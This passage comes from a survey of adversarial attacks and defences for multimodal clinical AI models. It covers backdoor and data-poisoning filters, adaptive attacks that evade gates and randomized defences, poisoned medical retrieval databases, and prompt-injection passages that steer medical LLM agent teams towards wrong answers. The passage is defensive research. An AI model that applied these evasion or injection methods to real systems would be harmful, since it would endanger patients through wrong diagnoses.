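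*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports a similar result for CASCADE, which looks for poisoned image-text pairs in training data. Its AUROC was 0.987 against an ordinary attack and about 0.94 to 0.96 against three attacks designed to evade it. The paper suggests that CASCADE held up because the attacks made images and captions agree in one set of features, while its first stage measures disagreement in another set, from a separate model. The result is encouraging, but the attacker did not optimise directly against the separate model's features.

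The most detailed test of this kind had mixed results. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a filter that removes poisoned image-text pairs before training. They argue that because attackers can often hide whatever makes an example look odd, a filter should measure something the attack depends on. Poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction, which tends to leave patterns across the dataset.

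TraceGuard measures six such patterns. One measure, neighbour support, compares an image's text with the texts of the ten most similar images. Low similarity is suspicious. Other measures look for repeated phrases and for phrases whose removal makes a text fit its neighbours better. The filter ranks all examples by several combinations of these measures and removes a group that ranks high in many of these rankings.

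Across 19 attack set-ups, the defense removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. A simple filter that only checked whether each image matched its own text removed 36.5% of the poisoned examples, and none for two of the attacks.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could vary the wording of the poisoned texts, alter the images by up to 8/255 per pixel, or do both. The table shows some of the results for three attacks, with attack success averaged over three training runs.

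| Attack | Version | Poisoned examples removed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | Original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| TGB | Original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| TGB | Two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

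The BadCLIP++ attacker hid almost every poisoned example from the filter, but the hidden examples no longer did much harm. Judged by the detection rate alone, the filter would seem to have failed completely. The text-guided backdoor (TGB) did evade the filter, and its success without the filter did not fall. That success appeared to rise, but it varied so much between training runs that the rise may be chance.

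The difference probably comes from what made each attack detectable. Repeated wording was the clearest sign of TGB, and the attacker could vary the wording without weakening the attack. Varying the wording did not hide BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav, whose images also had to change. A gate is harder to evade when it measures something the attack depends on rather than a side effect.

The filter also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in datasets that contained no poisoned ones, and 20% of those in a clean dataset that combined several sources. It can mistake unusual but legitimate examples for poisoned ones, just as an outlier gate can mistake a discordant patient's data for manipulated data.

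TraceGuard's main advantage is that poisoned training examples must work as a group and so leave shared patterns. It does not have this advantage against a single-channel attack on a patient, because an attacker who alters one X-ray needs only that X-ray to work.

### Clinical models that use agreement

Some clinical models use agreement between channels, mainly to handle missing or mismatched data. Rheude and colleagues' Gated Symile, for example, works with chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and laboratory values. Its main medical task is to find the X-ray that belongs to a given electrocardiogram and set of laboratory values.

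The model it builds on, Symile, multiplies the channels' features together, so an error in one channel grows with the size of the others. Gated Symile pulls a doubtful channel towards a learned neutral value. If a channel's features change by δ, the part that gets through is β·δ, apart from a final rescaling, with

β = 1 − α + α·(1 − p)·w.

α is the strength of the gate, p is the model's estimate that the other channels offer no reliable evidence, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that is high when the channel's features match those of the current X-ray. With α = 1, p = 0 and w = 0.1, the gate lets through only a tenth of the change.

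Rheude and colleagues derive from this a limit on how much one channel can distort the score. But w depends on the altered channel. If an attacker changes the laboratory values so that they still match a wrong X-ray well, w might stay at 0.9 and nine tenths of the change would reach the score. The limit is therefore useful against accidental mismatches but weaker against an attacker who optimises the match.

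In one experiment on artificial data, a channel was replaced with the same channel from another sample. Each channel then looks normal on its own and only the combination is wrong, so a distribution gate would not detect the swap. This is a good test of the agreement principle, but it uses swapped rather than optimised inputs.

*CLoE* (Tong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to weight four types of MRI scan when outlining brain tumours. Each type of scan produces its own outline. The model measures each outline's average similarity to the others, and a small network turns this similarity into weights for the combined result.

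Tong and colleagues note that the healthy background dominates such comparisons. Two outlines can agree almost perfectly over the whole brain and still disagree about a small tumour, so an attacker who removed one from a single scan would hardly lower that scan's overall agreement. CLoE adds a second measure that focuses on important regions, but it uses features from every available scan, including any altered one, to locate them.

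In tests with scans missing, the model scored 88.09 out of 100 for the whole tumour across 15 combinations of available scans, compared with 87.54 for the best competing method. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the scores were 65.06 and 65.00. That part shows mainly on the scan taken after the dye, so agreement with the other scans may be a poor guide to that scan's reliability, but the score differences are too small to be sure.

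No one appears to have published an attack that stays within the limits of an outlier gate and targets a clinical model combining a patient's own inputs. The closest medical study targets a reference database instead. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that retrieve similar past images and their reports as background for a vision-language model. The attacker adds 40 false entries, fewer than 1% of the database.

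The attacker makes each false entry look normal in two ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image by at most 16/255 per pixel so that it resembles a typical group of images in the database, which makes the system likely to retrieve it. A language model then rewrites the report to be wrong but plausible, for example by changing viral pneumonia to fluid in the lungs, which can look similar, or an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months.

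With one retrieval method, GPT-4o's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from about 90% to 78% on the Indiana X-rays, but only from about 38% to 37% on MIMIC-CXR. False entries designed to look plausible can still lower a model's accuracy. But the attacker in this study controlled both the image and the report in each entry, and making those two agree is much easier than making a false X-ray agree with laboratory values that the attacker cannot change.

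### Limiting a channel's influence

A model could move an outlying channel's value to the edge of the permitted range instead of excluding the channel. With a threshold of 3, the discordant patient's X-ray would count as +2.2 instead of +4, so the sum would be +0.6 and the diagnosis would be correct. This change doesn't help an attacker who knows the gate, because an attack designed to stay inside the gate already ends at the edge of the range.

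A crude attacker gains if the gate moves outliers to its edge instead of excluding them. For the patient with +0.5 and +0.3 from the other inputs, excluding an X-ray of −6 leaves the right answer, but moving it to the edge turns it into −2.6, which reverses the diagnosis. The better choice depends on whether the developer expects informed attackers and discordant patients, or mostly faulty files and careless forgeries.

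A simpler rule caps every channel's logit at a fixed value, such as 2 in either direction, without comparing the channels. No change to one channel can then reverse a diagnosis if the others add up to more than 2. The patient with +1.5 and +1 is safe because the sum cannot fall below +0.5. The discordant patient's sum is +0.4. The patient with +0.5 and +0.3 remains vulnerable.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces the whole channel and knows the rule. It requires that the channels are combined only in the final sum and that the attacker controls just one of them. It does not apply to early fusion, where one channel can change how another affects the classifier's output. Like the limit on evidence in the previous section, the cap also limits the influence of an unaltered X-ray.

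### Certified predictions

A certified defence proves, for a particular input, that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. *MMCert* does this for models with several inputs. Its limit is the number of elements the attacker may change in each channel, such as pixels or video frames, and each changed element may take any value. The method works as follows:

1. The program picks a small random part of each channel, and the model makes a prediction from these parts alone. It repeats this many times, 100 in the experiments.
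2. The most frequent prediction becomes the final one.
3. The program calculates q, the probability that a random selection contains none of the elements the attacker could have changed. The attack cannot affect those selections.
4. From the votes, it estimates a lower limit p_A for how often the model predicts the winning answer and an upper limit p_B for the runner-up. Apart from a small rounding correction, the prediction is certain to stay the same if p_A − p_B ≥ 2·(1 − q).

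In a test on recognising emotions from video and sound, each clip had 108 video frames, of which the model saw 5 at a time. If an attacker changes 8 frames and leaves the sound alone, q is 0.68, so the winning answer must lead by about 65 percentage points. If the attacker changes 14 or more, q falls below one half and the required lead exceeds 100 points, so no clip can receive a guarantee.

When an attacker could change 8 frames each of video and audio, *MMCert* guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of clips, while an earlier method that samples from all channels together guaranteed none. When the attacker could change 10 frames of each, *MMCert* also guaranteed none.

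These guarantees are sound, but they do not fit most attacks on clinical data. An invisible PGD attack slightly changes nearly every pixel, and replacing an X-ray changes the whole image, so both exceed any useful limit on the number of changed pixels. A laboratory panel has too few values for the guarantees to be useful. If a model read 5 of 20 values at a time and an attacker changed 2, the chance of reading neither changed value (q) would be 0.55, and the winning answer would need a lead of about 90 percentage points. With 3 changed values, no guarantee would be possible.

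The method is best suited to small local edits, such as a tumour that CT-GAN removes or adds. But the problem of the discordant patient recurs here. If a healthy scan is certified against changes to a certain number of voxels, the model must give the same answer when a real tumour of that size appears in the same place.

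## How medical defences are tested against attackers who know them

Certified guarantees cover few of the changes an attacker might make to clinical data, so researchers test most defences by attacking them. The result depends on which attack they use. If an ordinary PGD attack fails, the defence may have removed the weakness, or it may only have stopped PGD from finding it.

Most of the evidence in this section is medical, but none of the studies tested a defence for a model that combines a patient's scan with laboratory values or record data.

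### Attacking a defence through its own mechanism

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had generally tried to test their defences against attackers who knew how they worked, but the new attacks got around all thirteen. No single attack worked against every defence, so each attack had to be designed for the mechanism that was supposed to provide the protection.

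*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported a similar result for language models. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that an attacker adds to a model's input to change its output). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers proposing these defences had reported success rates near zero.

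A defence that rounds every pixel value before the model reads the image can look stronger than it is. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot determine how to change the image. The model may still be as easy to fool as before. An informed attacker keeps the rounding when checking the model's predictions but ignores it when computing gradients.

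### Averaging over random draws

Randomness can hide gradients too. Some defences change the network slightly each time it makes a prediction, so an attack computed for one version meets a different version. The attacker should then look for the change that does the most harm on average:

max E_r[ L( f_r(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k), y ) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here r is the random draw and E_r is the average over all draws. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient for many draws at every step and follows the average gradient.

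For example, suppose that raising one pixel increases the loss with an average gradient of +1, but that the gradient varies between draws in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right direction 58% of the time. The mean of 25 draws is right 84% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws is right 98% of the time but takes 100 times as much computation as a single draw.

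A randomised defence also gives a persistent attacker several chances. If an altered scan fools the model on 10% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters for someone who can resubmit an insurance claim, but less for someone who can alter a scan only once.

### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

A proper test of a model with a gate or detector attacks the classifier and the detector at once, for instance with the penalty L − λ·gᵢ from the previous section. An attack on the classifier alone may produce a wrong diagnosis that the detector catches, while an attack on the detector alone gets through but does no harm.

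The size of the penalty, λ, greatly affected how often the attack on FlowGuard succeeded, so a test that uses only one value of λ can miss the most harmful trade-off. In another method, the attacker takes steps that increase the diagnostic error until the diagnosis is wrong, then steps that lower the suspicion score, and switches back whenever the diagnosis becomes correct again.

If a model weights its channels by reliability, the attacker should try to raise the false channel's weight or lower the weights of intact channels that depend on it.

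### Robust-MAIL and its random filters

Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, describe Robust-MAIL, a network for medical images that relies on randomness for its defence. The network has a separate branch for each type of image and combines the branches with attention, which gives more weight to some features than to others. The defence has three parts:

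- The network replaces some of its learned image filters with filters made of random numbers.
- It multiplies the attention values by noise that is partly learned and partly random.
- It trains on attacked images.

Dhar and colleagues compared this defence with six others, which they built into the same network. They tested the defences against PGD with a budget of 4/255 and against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

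| Images | PGD, best other defence | PGD, Robust-MAIL | AutoAttack, best other defence | AutoAttack, Robust-MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 60.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 86.2 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Mammograms | 52.3 | 54.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| Tissue slides | 43.4 | 45.7 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Abdominal CT slices | 42.3 | 44.2 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Blood cells | 82.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 87.5 |

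The paper reports that Robust-MAIL outperformed the best other defence by up to 9.34%. Without any of its random parts, the network's accuracy under attack was 0% on skin lesions and 2.6% on chest X-rays. When the researchers raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, Robust-MAIL still outperformed the other defences, by up to 6.72% at 100 steps. The results tables do not include its accuracy on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers that accuracy, if at all.

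The attacks did not properly allow for the randomness. Dhar and colleagues computed each attack with one set of random filters and noise, then drew a new set for the prediction. They present this change as the reason the defence works, and they describe no averaging over draws. Their training procedure draws the filters once, before the first PGD step. If the tests did the same, all 100 steps refined an attack on a version of the network that would never make the prediction, and adding more steps could not replace averaging.

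The reported step size of 10/255 is also a problem, because it is larger than the whole range of changes permitted to a pixel, from −4/255 to +4/255. Every step therefore pushes the change to one end of the range, and the search can never settle on a value in between. PGD normally takes steps smaller than the budget so that it can reach those values.

Dhar and colleagues ran AutoAttack as a black-box attack, through a substitute network. Robust-MAIL's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD on all six datasets, which suggests that the substitute made AutoAttack the weaker test. AutoAttack could have been a stronger check if run directly on Robust-MAIL, because most of its attacks use the target's gradients and set their step sizes automatically.

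Robust-MAIL may still be robust, since training on attacked images often gives real protection. But its reported accuracies are upper limits, and an attack that averages over random draws could lower them.

The experiment provides even less evidence about manipulation of a single channel. Each of its six datasets contains only one type of image. Only one of the paper's 20 datasets, a collection of brain tumour scans, has several types of image from the same patient, and the researchers used it to test, without an attack, how well the network outlines tumours. Their formula for the attack allows the whole input to change, and they report no test in which one channel was false and the others stayed intact.

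### An attacker who rewrites the text

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested a medical defence against more demanding attackers. They studied systems in which several language models discuss a patient and agree on an answer. One, MDAgents, assigns each case to a single model or a team according to the case's difficulty. Another, MedAgents, has a group of specialist models discuss each case until they agree. The main test used 591 exam questions about patients.

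The attacker added one passage to the patient's record to steer the model towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight types of passage contained an instruction to the model, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing a consensus of specialists. Without a defence, these passages changed 22% to 61% of correct answers to the attacker's chosen answer, depending on the system.

Discussion between the models did not reliably help, because they all read the same false text. When MDAgents ran on Llama 3.3, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of unaltered records and almost two thirds of attacked ones. Models that share an input therefore do not act as independent channels.

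The defence separates what was found in the patient from what someone concluded about it:

1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as an observation, such as a test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation against the observations, without seeing the answer.
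4. The program deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again.

The defence reduced the success rate of the fixed passages to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy on unaltered records fell by less than half a percentage point.

Sakib and colleagues then let a language model rewrite the passage up to five times, showing it the system's answer before each rewrite. They counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The table compares the rewritten passages with the fixed ones for systems based on Qwen 3.8. The figures are percentages, based on 100 cases for the rewritten passages and on the full test for the fixed ones.

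| System and starting passage | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, with defence | Rewritten, no defence | Rewritten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, instruction | 79.5 | 9.1 | 84 | 35 |
| MDAgents, instruction | 57.6 | 9.1 | 77 | 31 |
| Single model, logical appeal | 38.4 | 6.3 | 54 | 29 |
| MDAgents, logical appeal | 38.1 | 4.4 | 64 | 27 |

The defence still lowered the attacker's success from 54–84% to 27–35%. But rewriting the passages made the attack three to six times as successful against the defended systems, so the test with fixed passages made the defence look much stronger than it was. The extra tries alone could explain much of this increase, since six independent tries with a 9.1% chance each would succeed at least once 44% of the time.

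The attacker in the table learned from the system's answers but did not know about the defence. Sakib and colleagues tested knowledge of the defence separately, using three fixed passages that each targeted one of its steps. One presented a recommendation as a finding, another argued against the other answers without naming the attacker's choice, and the third claimed that someone had already checked the recommendation against the findings. These passages succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defence and 19% to 52% without it. An attacker who knew the defence and could rewrite the text would probably do better than either of these attacks, but the researchers did not test one.

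The defence was also tested on true notes that supported the right answer. Adding such a note raised the accuracy of MDAgents from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest questions, the note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The defence keeps a note only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to delete notes containing information the model lacks. An outlier gate makes the same kind of mistake when it excludes the only channel that shows a disease.

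These results concern text, not a model that combines scans and measurements. The defence also assumes that all observations are true. If an attacker changed a laboratory value, the defence would use the false value as evidence and might delete a correct diagnosis that disagreed with it. Sakib and colleagues say that such changes have to be checked at the source of the data.

### Giving the attack a clinical goal

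Missing a tumour can harm a patient more than confusing two conditions that have the same treatment, but an attack that only maximises diagnostic error does not distinguish between these mistakes. Some recent attacks are therefore designed to cause a particular clinical mistake.

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes each chest X-ray by which of 17 clinical concepts it shows, such as a nodule, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A radiologist chose the concepts from phrases in real reports. The attack changes some of these concepts, either by swapping signs of the same disease or by adding signs of a second disease. It then edits the report to match and uses an image generator to produce a new X-ray from the edited report.

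The researchers produced 14,360 images in this way and tested them on seven image-only classifiers. They report an attack success rate of 80.1% overall, 88.2% when the attack added a second disease, and 47.3% when it stayed within the same disease.

These rates are hard to interpret. After the attack added a disease, a classifier passed only if its top two labels out of six were the original and the added one. Random guessing would fail this test 93% of the time. More than half of these images also started from a healthy patient, so the classifier apparently had to name both "healthy" and a disease. For changes within the same disease, a classifier that called every image pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) would fail 46.8% of the time, almost the same as the reported rate.

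Rafferty and colleagues also report no test with X-rays generated from unedited reports, so some of the failures may come from the image generator rather than the changed concepts. The attack picks its changes at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones. Its main contribution is a way to state an attacker's goal in terms a radiologist would use.

*No Evidence of Disease* (Irshad, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an optimised attack on two models that write reports on chest CT scans. The attack alters both the scan and the text prompt that guides the report. It could make the models leave out a dangerous finding, such as a nodule, which could delay treatment, or invent one, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. CT-GAN also hides or invents findings, but it does so by changing what the scan shows, whereas this attack targets what the model writes about the scan.

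Irshad and colleagues altered the scan and the prompt together, so their main result does not show what an attacker with access to only one of these inputs could achieve.

### Altering one channel or several

How much an attacker gains by altering a second channel depends on the model. In the Indiana experiment, once the report contained false synonyms, attacking the X-rays as well did little further harm to late fusion but a great deal to early fusion. If a model depends mainly on one channel, as late fusion seemed to depend on the text, an attacker who controls that channel gains little from a second.

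Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, make a similar comparison for vision-language models. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, finds the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, then alters only the background, changing ten patches by up to 16/255 per pixel. One part of the optimisation shifts the model's attention from the disease towards these patches. The attackers need no access to the target model, because they prepare the image on four publicly available models and rely on it also working on the target.

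The table shows how well three versions of the attack worked. A language model assigned the scores, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Target | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The attack that altered both inputs worked best against all three models, though against MedVLM-R1, a medical model, it was hardly better than the text-only attack. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two makes the attack stronger.

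However, it is doubtful that the table compares one altered channel with two. According to the paper's description of the method, the attack uses false text to help create a target image, then changes the patient's image to resemble it. The text in the patient's record would stay the same. But the paper's conclusion says that the attack alters both inputs. If the description of the method is right, all three columns show attacks on the image alone, and the false text only makes the image attack more effective.

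That reading would make the result more worrying for single-channel security, because changing the background of an image would be enough to mislead a commercial model, while a doctor examining the lesion would see it unchanged.

A change to one channel can also affect another. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems that search a medical database for text relevant to the patient's image and pass that text to a vision-language model. The attack altered only the image, so that the search returned text about the wrong diagnosis. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on average with suitable settings, and Shang and colleagues report that it remained effective against four standard ways of cleaning images.

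The retrieved text then supports the false image, so an agreement gate that compared the two would find no conflict.

### A test protocol for clinical models

These studies and the earlier ones suggest what a convincing test of a defended clinical model would include. No published study appears to have carried out all of it:

1. The testers state who the attacker is, which channels that person can alter, by how much and how often. They set the limit for each channel in its own units, such as brightness levels for an X-ray and plausible, mutually consistent changes for laboratory values.
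2. They attack each channel in turn while the others stay intact, and report the worst result. They also report how the model performs without that channel.
3. They attack the complete system, including the defence. If the defence is random, they average over draws. If it has a gate, the altered channel must pass it.
4. They run the defence on unaltered data from discordant patients and count how often it excludes an honest channel and how often this changes a correct diagnosis.
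5. They weigh the errors by the harm each would do to the patient.
6. They repeat the attack on any group of channels that one person could plausibly alter, such as the notes and the medication list.

The worst result in step 2 can mean the result for the worst single channel or for the worst channel for each patient. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 sick patients correctly, and attacks reverse 20 of those diagnoses through the X-ray, 15 through the laboratory values and 25 through the notes. The worst single channel is the notes, with 25 reversals. An attacker who can choose a different channel for each patient could reverse up to 60, if the three attacks succeed on different patients. A test should report both figures, because an intruder in the image archive can alter only the images, while an insider might be able to choose the channel.

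Step 3 needs an exception for attackers who want the gate to exclude an unmanipulated channel. Testers should therefore check whether the final diagnosis is correct, as well as whether the manipulated channel passed the gate.

Simple checks can reveal a weak attack. Accuracy should not rise as the attacker's budget grows, but RDML's did. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as much damage as one prepared on a substitute model. An attack with no limit on the change can replace the channel's input completely, so it should do as much harm as any false input could. If a test fails one of these checks, the search for attacks probably missed stronger ones.

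Weighting errors by their harm can change which defence looks better. In the following invented example, a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false cancer diagnosis.

| Defence | Missed cancers | False cancer diagnoses | Total errors | Errors weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 35 | 260 |

Defence A does less harm than defence B, even though it makes more errors. Clinicians should set the weight given to each type of error separately for each disease, since a false diagnosis that leads to major surgery may be as harmful as a delayed one. The weights should also reflect the attacker's goal. An attacker who bills for needless treatment wants false diagnoses, so a test for that threat should mainly measure those.

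### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against evasion attacks ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake") and poisoned training data. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body.

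The law originally applied these duties to AI in such products from August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 does not specify a test, so a developer could comply without attacking each channel separately, unless technical standards or certification bodies require it.

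Since March 2023, United States law has set security requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers seeking approval must submit a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its cybersecurity guidance in June 2025 to explain these duties. The non-binding guidance recommends modelling the likely threats and having experts try to break into the device.

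The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 deals with AI more directly and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. It sets no minimum accuracy under attack and has no recommendation to test devices with one false input and the others intact. A manufacturer could still include such a test in its threat model, and would have good reason to if its device accepts images from a hospital network.
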